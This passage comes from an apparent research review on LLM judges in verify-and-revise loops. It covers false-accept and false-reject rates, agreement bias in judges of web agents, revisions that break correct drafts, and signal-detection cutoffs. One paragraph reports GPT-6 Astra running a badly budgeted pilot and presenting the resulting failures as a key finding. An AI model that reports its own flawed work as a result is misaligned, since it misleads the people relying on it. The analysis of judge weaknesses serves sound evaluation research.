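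A more serious reservation about the improved designs is that the team built them after studying the original loop's failures, then tested them on the same 300 questions. Both designs beat the workflow without a loop by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.039 and p = 0.012), but some of that gain may come from fitting the designs to these particular mistakes. The team calls for confirmation on new questions and other models.

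The hardest category, questions that compare two groups or periods, accounted for 17 of the 58 wrong answers. In the final test, no configuration with the improved judge repaired any of them, and the only regression was also a comparison question. The model may be unable to write the right query for such questions, however clear the critique.

Using cruder, fixed rules to make the check more active did not work. The rules flagged results with suspicious shapes, such as an empty table or a seasonal breakdown with more than four groups. They would catch the monthly counts from Milwaukee, but they would also flag a correct result that happened to be empty. Used alone, they gained one answer. Combined with the original judge and a vote among five candidate queries, they came with 23 regressions and nearly four times the waiting time. Because the vote also changed which query the judge saw first,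 it is unclear how much of the damage came from unnecessary revisions.

### Agreement bias

The leniency of the crash-query judge also appears in larger models and in tasks other than SQL. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge about 1,300 recorded runs in which agents had used websites or desktop software. The models tended to approve flawed behaviour, a pattern the paper calls agreement bias.

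Each judge saw the task and the whole run as a series of screenshots and actions, and chose between success, partial success and failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. The correct verdicts came from scripts with access to the true state of the website or computer, and the researchers had first repaired faults in some of these scripts. They tested fourteen judge configurations, and the table converts the results for five of them into the terms used here. The two right-hand columns show the same judges with a remedy described below.

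| Judge | FA | FR | J | FA, two-step method | FR, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 0.30 | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 4% | 0.36 | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 7% | 0.44 | 30% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 0.54 | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 0.64 | 13% | 15% |

Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted 96% of the successful runs, but it also accepted two thirds of the failures. The first rate alone would make it look like a good judge. Accuracy figures can also hide this problem, so the researchers urge others to publish both rates.

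In a typical mistake, the agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of some kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without sorting by price or checking out. The judge approved the run and gave reasons for calling it correct. In another case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's run supported.

Common remedies made little difference. On the web tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the false-accept rate only from 56% to 53%, and taking a majority of several verdicts lowered it to 52%. Asking for a plain choice between success and failure raised it to 64%. The bias towards approval also remained after averaging over 28 ways of wording and scoring the question.

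Stronger judges were less lenient, but GPT-5's lower false-accept rate may partly reflect the runs it judged. These all came from two agents, one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other on UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers. Andrade and colleagues found the bias more severe when the agent was strong relative to the judge. A judge that checks work from a model at its own level, as most loops require, may therefore do worse than these rates suggest.

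In one experiment, an agent retried web tasks in a *Reflexion* loop. Its success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds when scripts judged its attempts, but soon levelled off after a minimal gain when an ordinary model judged them. The agent could clearly use corrections when it got them, so the judge was the main obstacle here, unlike in the crash-query loop.

In the two-step remedy, the model first sees only the request and the opening screenshot, and describes what success would look like. It then judges the full run against that description. In the web-task loop, this raised the gain to as much as 10.4 points, about half the gain from using the scripts. The remedy also causes judges to reject more correct runs, but every judge in the table got better at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

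Andrade and colleagues suggest two reasons why models fail to apply standards they can state. Training on human approval may teach models to confuse what is true with what pleases people, and models may store knowledge in ways that make it hard to reach when a question takes certain forms. They did not test either explanation. In Zhou's experiments, which isolate one step of the process more cleanly, a judge told to work out an arithmetic problem for itself and compare still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2%, even though the answer under review was still visible.

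The judge in that test could solve about 93% of the problems itself. If it had worked independently and accepted only exact matches, it could have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers, because it would accept one only after making the same mistake. The acceptances above 7% must come from the influence of the answer it was shown. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a judge can compare two final numbers exactly. A judge of a report or a web session has no single answer to commit to, and the description in the two-step method is only a rough substitute.

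### Errors that writer and judge share

A judge can also be lenient because it makes the same mistakes as the writer. If a model misreads a question when drafting an answer, a second copy may misread it the same way when checking, and so pass the wrong answer.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) formalises this as a shared blind spot, meaning a class of inputs on which the writer is unusually likely to be wrong and the judge is unusually likely to accept its errors. If the judge's verdict adds no information about correctness once the draft and the blind spot are fixed, then any number of verdicts can reveal no more about correctness than the blind spot itself does. Ten approvals in a row may therefore provide no more evidence than one, or none at all.

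A second result is that a judge's approval can multiply the odds that a draft is correct by at most 1/FA. This limit is 1.67 for the original crash-query judge and 1.08 for the checklist judge. In the replay, approval from the original judge raised the chance that a query was correct from 81.5% to 87.2%, and approval from the checklist judge raised it from 81.5% to 82.4%.

The second result holds regardless of why the judge is lenient. Brilliant defines the coupling between the two models' errors as the probability that the judge accepts a wrong draft, which is FA. But a judge that approves everything has an FA of 1 even if it shares none of the writer's misconceptions. Showing that the two models share errors requires evidence about which wrong drafts the judge accepts.

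Judges from other developers, which had played no part in training Zhou's model, also became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Google's Gemma-3-12B went from accepting 76% of them to 92%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 48% to 57%. Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family, went from 57% to 77%. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. These judges may share a tendency to accept answers that look well made, more than a specific gap in knowledge.

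Other evidence suggests that models often have the knowledge they need to correct their errors. Brilliant cites experiments by Tsui in which 14 models failed, on average 64.5% of the time, to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" and a remark that there might be a mistake cut this failure rate by 89.3%. The models' knowledge was the same with and without this prompt, so ignorance shared by the writer and judge can't explain the difference. Brilliant proposes having a fresh copy of the model judge the draft without seeing the reasoning that produced it, which would remove the cue that the work is its own.

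*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) studies judges that decide, without a reference answer, which changes to an agent's written skills to keep. It argues that a judge can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the task, and that lack of competence, rather than general bias, explains where such judges fail. Zhou's arithmetic judge is a counterexample to the second claim, since it could solve nearly all the problems but still approved most of the wrong answers. Competence still matters on harder tasks, where a judge has no sound answer to commit to.

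In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models write eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. This gap was larger for the stronger of the two writers tested. Letting a stronger model from another family choose raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and letting a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3. Those changes amount to three problems and two problems, so their direction is suggestive at best. Choosing among answers is also easier in one respect than accepting or rejecting a single draft, because the judge can compare them.

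### Preference for one's own output

Models sometimes rate their own text above text by others. In a loop where the same model drafts and judges, this self-preference would raise FA, since the wrong drafts it reviews are its own. A model may also rate its own answers higher because they are better, so a fair test of self-preference needs to compare answers of equal quality.

Self-preference can't fully explain this leniency. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when the judge and agent came from different model families, and the judges saw screenshots and actions with the agent's own text removed. In Zhou's comparison, before any training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while Gemma accepted 76% of them and Llama 48%. If self-preference were the main cause, Qwen should have been the most lenient of the three. Replacing a self-judge with another model may therefore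 help or hurt, depending on the model chosen.

Not all models judge their own answers leniently. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong arithmetic answers, and Zhou's training had a weaker effect on it.

Published false-accept rates don't yet cover the newest models, but there are signs that the problem persists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. None of the models met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

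*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (the amount of text allowed per run) so small that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A competent reviewer would have sent the experiment back.

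These observations of models at work do not provide a false-accept rate for the ceiling formula. The tests also don't distinguish a model that checks its work and wrongly approves it from one that never checks. In either case, the loop's users get the first attempt.

### A lenient judge and an agent's stock of skills

Some agents save what they learn from one task for later ones, for instance in a library of skills (written instructions or pieces of code). To keep bad advice from building up, the agent discards skills that lead to failures. If a judge decides what counts as a failure, a lenient judge can leave bad skills in the library, just as it can prevent revision.

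In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with a grader that made no errors and added errors to its verdicts. They mainly tested an agent that writes reports, and also ran a check on code generation. The agent kept discarding bad skills when the added errors ran equally in both directions. But when failures were graded as passes, it stopped discarding them once the rate of false passes crossed a sharp threshold, and no amount of further experience made it start again.

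A simplified rule, not taken from the paper, shows how a threshold like that can arise. Suppose an agent drops any skill whose recorded failure rate exceeds 30%, and one skill really fails 60% of the time. If the judge never marks a success as a failure, the recorded rate is 0.6 × (1 − FA). At an FA of 0.4, the recorded rate is 36% and the agent drops the skill. At 0.6, the rate is 24% and the agent keeps it, and more trials only make the agent more certain of the 24% figure. The agent drops this skill only if FA is below 0.5. If the judge instead mislabels 20% of failures and 20% of successes, the recorded rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, and the agent still drops the skill.

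A limit on the size of the skill library can hide the breakdown. Agents often remove skills to stay under such a limit, so skills keep disappearing after the judge has stopped identifying the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these removals from removals of skills judged to be bad. They found that false passes stopped the second kind across the domains and failure rates they tried, unless the grader made almost no false passes.

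Quality fell only where the same false passes also deprived the agent of the failures it needed to write new skills. Elsewhere it held steady, and no overall measure showed that the clean-up had stopped. Steady quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge is working, because the agent may not yet have met the tasks on which its bad skills matter. It is also weak evidence when a loop's first drafts happen to be good.

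## Revisions set off by false alarms

A lenient judge leaves first drafts unchanged, but a judge that rejects correct drafts can lower a loop's accuracy, because each false alarm starts a revision that may make a correct answer wrong. With enough false alarms, the loop's final answers are less accurate than its first drafts.

Three separate faults can play a part:

- The judge rejects a correct draft (a false rejection, which FR measures).
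- The judge names a defect that the draft does not have (a false complaint).
- The revision breaks something that was right (damage, which D measures for correct drafts).

Any of these can occur without the others. A judge that returns only yes or no can reject a correct draft without making a complaint, and a reviser can break one part of a draft while acting on a sound complaint about another. The judge that Wu and colleagues tested split four to four on a correct arithmetic answer, which counted as a rejection and triggered a revision. The revision went wrong because the researchers had deliberately changed "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes" in the reviser's copy of the problem. The judge, which had the original problem, then accepted the wrong answer by six votes to two.

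A false alarm is hard to detect when the judge rejects a wrong draft for the wrong reason. The verdict is correct, so it lowers FA, but the complaint directs the reviser to a part of the draft that was fine. The reviser may leave the real error in place and add a new one. FA and FR don't measure the judge's mistake, which lowers the repair rate, R, and so looks like a weakness of the reviser. Detecting it requires comparing the complaint with the actual fault.

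### The expected gain from one round

Only rejected drafts change in a round. A share (1 − q)(1 − FA) of all drafts are wrong and rejected, and the reviser fixes a fraction R of them. A share q × FR are correct and rejected, and the reviser breaks a fraction D of them. The expected change in accuracy is therefore

gain = (1 − q)(1 − FA)R − q × FR × D.

In the first section's example of 100 drafts, the loop gains three answers and loses one.

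Wu and colleagues measured all four rates for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that drafted, judged and revised solutions to GSM8K problems. In the favourable setting, the loop ran normally. In the stress setting, the researchers altered numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of each problem. The table shows the formula's results for their single-vote rates, assuming that 70% of first drafts are correct, which is close to the real share in both settings.

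| | Favourable setting | Stress setting |
|---|---|---|
| FA | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| FR | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| R | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| D | 2.0% | 78.6% |
| Wrong drafts fixed, per 100 drafts | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Correct drafts broken, per 100 drafts | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Gain in percentage points | +6.9 | −3.6 |

Whether the loop helps or harms here depends on the reviser. The two judges are similar, though the stress judge is slightly better (its J is 0.46, against 0.39 for the favourable judge). Exchanging them would change little, since the favourable reviser would still gain 7.8 points with the stress judge, and the stress reviser would still lose 3.9 points with the favourable judge.

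The loop breaks even when the two terms of the formula are equal, which happens at

q = (1 − FA)R / [(1 − FA)R + FR × D].

The loop lowers accuracy when the writer's first-draft accuracy is above the break-even point, which is 98.6% in the favourable setting and 59.4% in the stress setting. A loop that helps a weak writer can therefore harm a strong one even if all four rates stay the same, because a strong writer leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts that revision could make wrong.

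An equivalent test uses only the rejected drafts. Revising them helps if the share that are correct is below R / (R + D). Wu and colleagues also use this threshold in their stopping rule. About 40% of rejected drafts are correct in both settings, while the threshold is 95% in the favourable setting and 29% in the stress setting.

Even a good judge does not guarantee a gain. On MATH-500, about 80% of first drafts were correct. The judge, a model trained to score the steps of a solution, had an FA of 11% and an FR of 12%. The reviser fixed only 2% of wrong drafts and broke 62% of correct ones. By the formula, one round would lower accuracy by about 5.4 points.

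The researchers sabotaged the reviser in the stress setting, so the results show the effect of a high damage rate but give little evidence of how often revisers are that destructive. They also measured R and D in runs that revised every draft, but the formula requires the rates for rejected drafts. Correct drafts that a judge rejects may be unusual or badly explained, and so easier to break than the average correct draft. Later rounds can undo some of the damage if the judge catches it, but in the stress runs the judge's majority vote approved 24% of the revisions that had broken a correct draft.

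### Code reviewers that reject correct code

Code review provides the clearest example of how high the false-reject rate can go. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a description of what a Python function should do and code for it, then asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, each with one correct version of the code and one with a bug.

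The simplest prompt required only a yes or no, while the fullest also required the model to explain any "no" and fix the code, which is close to what a judge must do in a verify-and-revise loop. The table gives the results on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | FR, yes or no only | FR, with explanation and fix | FA, yes or no only | FA, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
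| GPT-4o | 36% | 88% | 4% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 62% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61% | 74% | 5% | 4% |

With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184, but it also caught nearly all of the 19 faulty programs it had accepted before. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the content of the explanation probably did not affect the verdict. The request for an explanation and a fix seems to have been enough to make GPT-4o reject more programs.

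The change lowers the loop's break-even point. Suppose 80% of first drafts are correct and the reviser fixes half of the wrong drafts it receives. With GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts, the loop improves accuracy as long as the reviser breaks fewer than 34% of the correct drafts it receives. With the fullest prompt, the limit is 14%.

Most of the complaints gave the reviser little useful information. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% on a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. In 93% of the 61 answers in which GPT-4o contradicted itself, it rejected a program and then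 gave an explanation that supported accepting it.

The experiment also provides evidence on how often models reject wrong drafts for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty code, its explanation matched the type of bug in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Across all five models, the range was 38% to 75%. GPT-4o also graded whether the explanations matched the benchmark's labels. The mismatches probably overstate the problem. In one printed example, a function that should count digits has a loop that stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model objected to that condition, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the benchmark's label was a wrong value. A reviser could have fixed the program from that explanation.

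Some of the false rejections may also be defensible, because a short description can permit several behaviours and the benchmark treats only one as correct. Still, the judges of web agents were much more lenient. GPT-5, the strictest of the five judges tabulated from Andrade and colleagues' tests, rejected only 14% of successful runs. Whether a model approves too much or too little evidently depends on the task and the prompt, so a false-reject rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

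Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running both the original code and the model's proposed fix against tests. If the original passed, the program normally overturned the rejection. This cut GPT-4o's false-reject rate on MBPP from 89% to 40%. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, and a model's verdict is much less useful in a loop that already has reliable tests.

### Feedback that does more harm than none

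Error rates describe verdicts, but the reviser also acts on the complaints. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared five kinds of feedback in the same loop:

- free-text complaints from an uninformed judge, which lacked material that the draft had to respect
- free-text complaints from an informed judge, which had that material
- a list from the informed judge of the types of requirement the draft had failed
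- a bare instruction to revise, with no report
- a perfect report from a program that checked the draft.

If a judge or the checking program reported no fault, the draft stayed as it was. The bare instruction applied to every draft.

The main test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet a total of 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and each one went back to the model that wrote it for revision. The team repeated the experiment on 300 factual questions from HaluEval and 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with Llama as the reviser. Automatic checks scored every revision, so a lenient judge could not inflate the scores.

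The uninformed judge received only the response on IFEval and only the worked solution on GSM8K. On HaluEval it received the question and the answer, but not the facts the answer should be based on.

| Feedback | IFEval, requirements met | HaluEval, answers correct | GSM8K, solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge, free text | 88% | 78% | 86% |
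| Informed judge, list of types | 85% | – | – |
| Bare instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, every kind of feedback led to a similar number of repairs, between 90 and 128, but the damage differed far more. Revisions broke 331 previously met requirements after feedback from the uninformed judge, 64 after the informed judge's free text, 56 after the bare instruction and 13 after the perfect report.

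The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 requirements that the reviser broke, so false complaints directly explain a little over half of the damage. The reviser broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while changing something else. Any unnecessary revision carries this risk.

Most of the harm came in the first round. In a three-round run on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second, and 68% after the third. In a separate run, having the reviser act only on the judge's most severe complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10 points to 4.

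A more realistic case than a judge that cannot see the task at all is one that sees the user's request but not the rules a developer has placed elsewhere, such as a required format. To imitate this, the team had a model rewrite each request without its checkable requirements and showed the judge the rewritten version. One round of revision then lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, breaking 66 requirements and fixing 28. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. The bare instruction to revise had raised that share by about 6 points on the same responses.

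Even when Gemini saw the user's full instruction, its complaints added little. With them, the reviser scored only about one point higher than with a bare instruction to revise on all 1,080 responses, and slightly lower after one round on the smaller set. The reviser had the user's instruction in both cases, so it could find many of its own omissions by rereading that instruction.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in the informed role. One round raised scores by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. Without the missing material, the same model lowered scores on all three. Two further runs of each test moved scores in the same directions. The material appears necessary for useful feedback on these tasks, but some judges use it much better than others.

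### False alarms from missing evidence

The same paper tested judges outside the loop to see how the missing material affects their verdicts. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a label for each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the false sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%, respectively. Its discrimination, J, rose from 0.13 to 0.54, entirely because it raised fewer false alarms.

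A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking whether a document supports a claim. For all three, J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it, although the most expensive model costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

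Extra material can also cause false alarms. When Gemini received a correct reference summary beside the news article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%, probably because it objected to true statements that the summary left out. On HaluEval questions, where only one answer is correct, a reference answer improved the judge's verdicts. But when the judge saw the question and answer without any source, it flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. The prompt wording also differed between those two tests, so the question may not be the whole cause.

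### When most drafts are already right

The GSM8K results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama had solved 265 of the 300 problems. The bare instruction to revise was in effect a false alarm for every correct solution. It led Llama to break 69 of them, a damage rate of 26%, and to fix 11 of the 35 wrong ones.

Feedback from the informed Gemini judge was much better targeted. The loop fixed 23 of the 35 wrong solutions (66%) and broke 29 of the 265 correct ones (11%). The number of correct answers still fell by six, because the fix rate was six times the break rate but there were more than seven times as many correct solutions as wrong ones.

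On GSM8K, the perfect report flagged wrong answers without locating the errors. It led to fewer repairs (nine) but broke no correct answers. On this task, correct verdicts with no diagnosis therefore helped more than Gemini's diagnoses with its unreliable verdicts. Haiku's informed feedback helped more than either, with a net gain of 17 answers.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* suggests why a bare instruction to revise helped on IFEval and did so much harm in arithmetic. On IFEval, a model can reread the task and find a requirement it missed. After finishing a calculation, it has nothing new to consult, so pressure to revise may lead it to replace a correct answer. The experiments did not test this explanation.

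### Predictions that failed

The team wrote down 83 testable claims before the runs and tested 81 of them. Of those 81, 32 met their numerical targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. The main claims about harm held on IFEval, where the uninformed judge's feedback broke more than it fixed, did worse than the bare instruction, and lowered the result in every round.

Claims about how to make feedback useful did less well:

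- The team expected a list of failed requirement types to work better than free text. It broke more requirements (78 against 64) and gained less.
- The team expected a gain of at least three extra points from asking the judge whether the response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good. The change reduced false complaints about satisfied requirements from 55% to 41%, but the loop gained no more than before.
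- On HaluEval, the team expected the informed judge to add at least five points. With Gemini, it added 1.3.

The team's predicted ranking of the feedback failed on IFEval, but the team then noticed that the results tracked the accuracy of the complaints. It predicted the same pattern for HaluEval and GSM8K and found it on both. This confirmation is weak because each ranking contained only three kinds of feedback, which gave the predicted order a one-in-six chance of arising at random, and because one of the three was perfect by design. The team also kept its predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify when it wrote them.

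### Complaints about extracted tables

Judge feedback also failed to help reliably when a model converted images of tables into HTML. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite extract each table, score its own output, list the errors and revise. The loop ran seven revisions regardless of the score, so the experiment tests the judge's error lists more than its ability to decide when to stop revising. A program scored each version's similarity to the benchmark's reference table from 0 to 1.

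On 476 tables from financial reports, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from a wider range of documents, the average barely moved, although 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

Kim checked 48 complaints against the benchmark's tables. Twelve described real errors, and 28 conflicted with the benchmark. When the reviser acted on a complaint, similarity rose in 11 of 12 cases where the error was real and fell in 13 of 16 where the complaint conflicted with the benchmark. A language model helped assign these labels. When Kim relabelled the complaints without seeing the earlier labels, the result for conflicting complaints weakened to 13 of 20. The sample deliberately covered large losses as well as improvements, so it can't show how common false complaints are overall.

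Most of the conflicts concerned conventions. In one financial table, the benchmark placed a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column. The judge flagged this as obscuring the hierarchy, and the reviser turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. A human reader might prefer the new version, but the judge had no access to the convention the output was supposed to follow, just as the IFEval judge had no access to the hidden requirements.

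A control experiment suggests that the false complaints did not cause the overall decline. Kim removed the complaints and told the model only to improve its previous output. On the 99 financial tables that both versions of the loop completed, the average loss was 0.012 with or without the complaints. The complaints made the model change its output more often (in 46% of revisions instead of 16%) and affected which tables got worse. As with GSM8K, the instruction to improve did damage without any false complaint. The size of that damage is uncertain because the average loss was only 0.003 in a later run without complaints on all 476 tables.

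The effect also varied with the model that wrote and revised the tables. On 100 financial tables with the same judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 and gained 0.09, while Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06. This fits the break-even formula, in which better first drafts leave less to improve and more to damage. Three other models showed no significant change, and the models differ in how well they revise, so starting quality may not be the only reason for the difference.

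Kim reduced the worst damage by telling the reviser to keep the previous version unless the image clearly showed an error. Without judge feedback, this instruction cut the number of financial tables that lost more than 0.10 from 17 to 4 out of 476, though it did not raise the average above that of the first outputs. The instruction did not clearly help when the reviser also received the judge's feedback. In a smaller exploratory run of that setup, 12% of tables lost that much with the instruction and 11% without it.

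## Strictness and the ability to tell good drafts from bad

The same judge can miss errors or raise false alarms, depending on how strict it is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a judge's strictness from its ability to tell correct drafts from wrong ones.

The theory treats each draft's apparent soundness as a number, called the evidence, and assumes that the judge accepts a draft when this number is above a cutoff, c. In the simplest version, the evidence for wrong drafts follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the evidence for correct drafts follows one centred on d. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some wrong drafts look sound and some correct ones look faulty. The distance d, which measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of draft, is usually called sensitivity, or d′. The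 error rates are

FA = 1 − Φ(c) and FR = Φ(c − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Raising the cutoff lowers FA and raises FR. The judge's ROC curve plots the share of correct drafts accepted against the share of wrong drafts accepted at every cutoff, from one that rejects everything to one that accepts everything. If d is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal. As d grows, the curve bends further towards the corner where the judge accepts every correct draft and no wrong ones. Changing the cutoff moves the judge along its curve but cannot improve the curve, which requires a larger d.

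The table shows one judge, with d = 1, at three cutoffs. It assumes 80% of first drafts are correct, and the reviser fixes 40% of the wrong drafts it receives (R = 0.4) and breaks 20% of the correct ones (D = 0.2). The gain comes from the formula for one round of revision.

| Cutoff c | FA | FR | Gain in percentage points | Evaluator ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 7% | +1.4 | 86% |
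| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | +0.6 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | −3.6 | 99% |

The judge misses more than two thirds of the errors at the lowest cutoff and rejects more than two thirds of the correct drafts at the highest. The strictest setting has the highest ceiling but the worst result, so a designer who only tries to raise the ceiling can make the loop harmful.

### The best cutoff for a loop

Raising the cutoff slightly sends a few more borderline drafts to the reviser. This helps as long as the expected repairs among them outnumber the expected breakages. At the best cutoff the two are equal, which happens at

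c = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − q)R / (qD)].

The first term, d/2, is the midpoint between the two bell curves, where FA and FR are equal. The second term moves the cutoff away from the midpoint. When most drafts are correct or the reviser breaks drafts easily, this term is negative and the best judge is more lenient. Because the logarithm is divided by d, a weaker judge needs a larger adjustment.

With the values above, the best cutoff is −0.19 and the gain is about 1.5 points. The next table gives the best setting for other judges and writers, with the same reviser.

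| First drafts correct | d | Best cutoff | FA | FR | Drafts sent back | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | −1.14 | 87% | 5% | 7% | +0.2 |
| 80% | 1 | −0.19 | 58% | 12% | 18% | +1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.65 | 26% | 9% | 22% | +4.5 |
| 80% | Perfect judge | – | 0% | 0% | 20% | +8.0 |
| 95% | 1 | −1.75 | 96% | 0.3% | 0.5% | +0.02 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.19 | 12% | 58% | 73% | +11.9 |

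When most drafts are right and the judge is weak, it can therefore be best for the loop to send back very few drafts. In the first row, the best setting passes 87% of wrong drafts, and a stricter one would do worse. With 95% of drafts correct and d = 1, the judge at its best setting sends back one draft in 200, and the gain is too small to justify running it. For the judge with d = 1, tuning the cutoff from 0.5 to its best value adds less than one point, while doubling d adds three.

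Judges this weak are realistic. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and internal activity indicate whether its answer is right. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. In the simple bell-curve model, those areas correspond to a d of about 0.5 to 1.7.

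The case for leniency assumes that all wrong final answers are equally harmful, so it fails when a missed error does far more harm than a broken draft. For example, an agent's undetected mistake in a payment may be expensive, while a revision that breaks a program may be obvious as soon as someone runs it. If fixing one original error is worth breaking w correct drafts, w multiplies the ratio inside the logarithm. With w = 10, d = 1 and 80% of drafts correct, the best cutoff rises to 2.11. Per 100 drafts, the loop then fixes about eight errors and breaks about 14 correct drafts. Accuracy falls by six points, but the owner still benefits.

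Leniency is also wrong when the writer is poor, as in the last row of the table, or when the reviser rarely breaks anything. The formula covers a single round and assumes that R and D are the same for borderline drafts as for others, so it is more useful for deciding whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient than for calculating the exact setting.

### Separating the two in measured judges

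With z as the inverse of Φ, the model gives both quantities from a judge's error rates:

d = −z(FA) − z(FR) and c = −z(FA).

The discrimination measure J depends on both strictness and the ability to tell good drafts from bad. For the judge with d = 1, J is 0.38 at the middle cutoff and 0.24 at the other two, although the judge's ability is the same at all three. A change in J can therefore come from strictness alone. The formulas give these values for three changes to judges whose error rates appear earlier.

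| Judge and change | J | d | Cutoff c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-query judge, given an evidence checklist | 0.33 → 0.06 | 1.2 → 0.8 | −0.3 → −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite, two-step method | 0.30 → 0.41 | 1.3 → 1.3 | −0.4 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5, two-step method | 0.64 → 0.72 | 1.9 → 2.2 | 0.8 → 1.1 |

The checklist removed nearly all of the crash-query judge's ability to tell good drafts from bad as measured by J, but according to the signal-detection estimate it mostly made the judge more lenient. The remaining fall in d depends on very few cases, because d would have stayed at 1.2 if the judge had rejected one correct query instead of three.

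In the two-step method, a judge of web agents first describes what success would look like. This raised J for both models in the table. Gemini 2.5 Lite's whole gain came from a stricter cutoff, while GPT-5 also got better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

### What moves the cutoff

A judge's earlier work can change how strict it is. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open-weight models on step-by-step mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in each faulty solution. They drew 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions and used 465 of the correct ones in the comparisons below.

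For some judgments, the model's context included an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked and then corrected a solution to a different problem. In a control condition, the context included an exchange of similar length in which the model only restated a problem. The request to judge the new solution was the same in every condition.

| Model | FR, no earlier exchange | FR, after a check and repair | FA, no earlier exchange | FA, after a check and repair |
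|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
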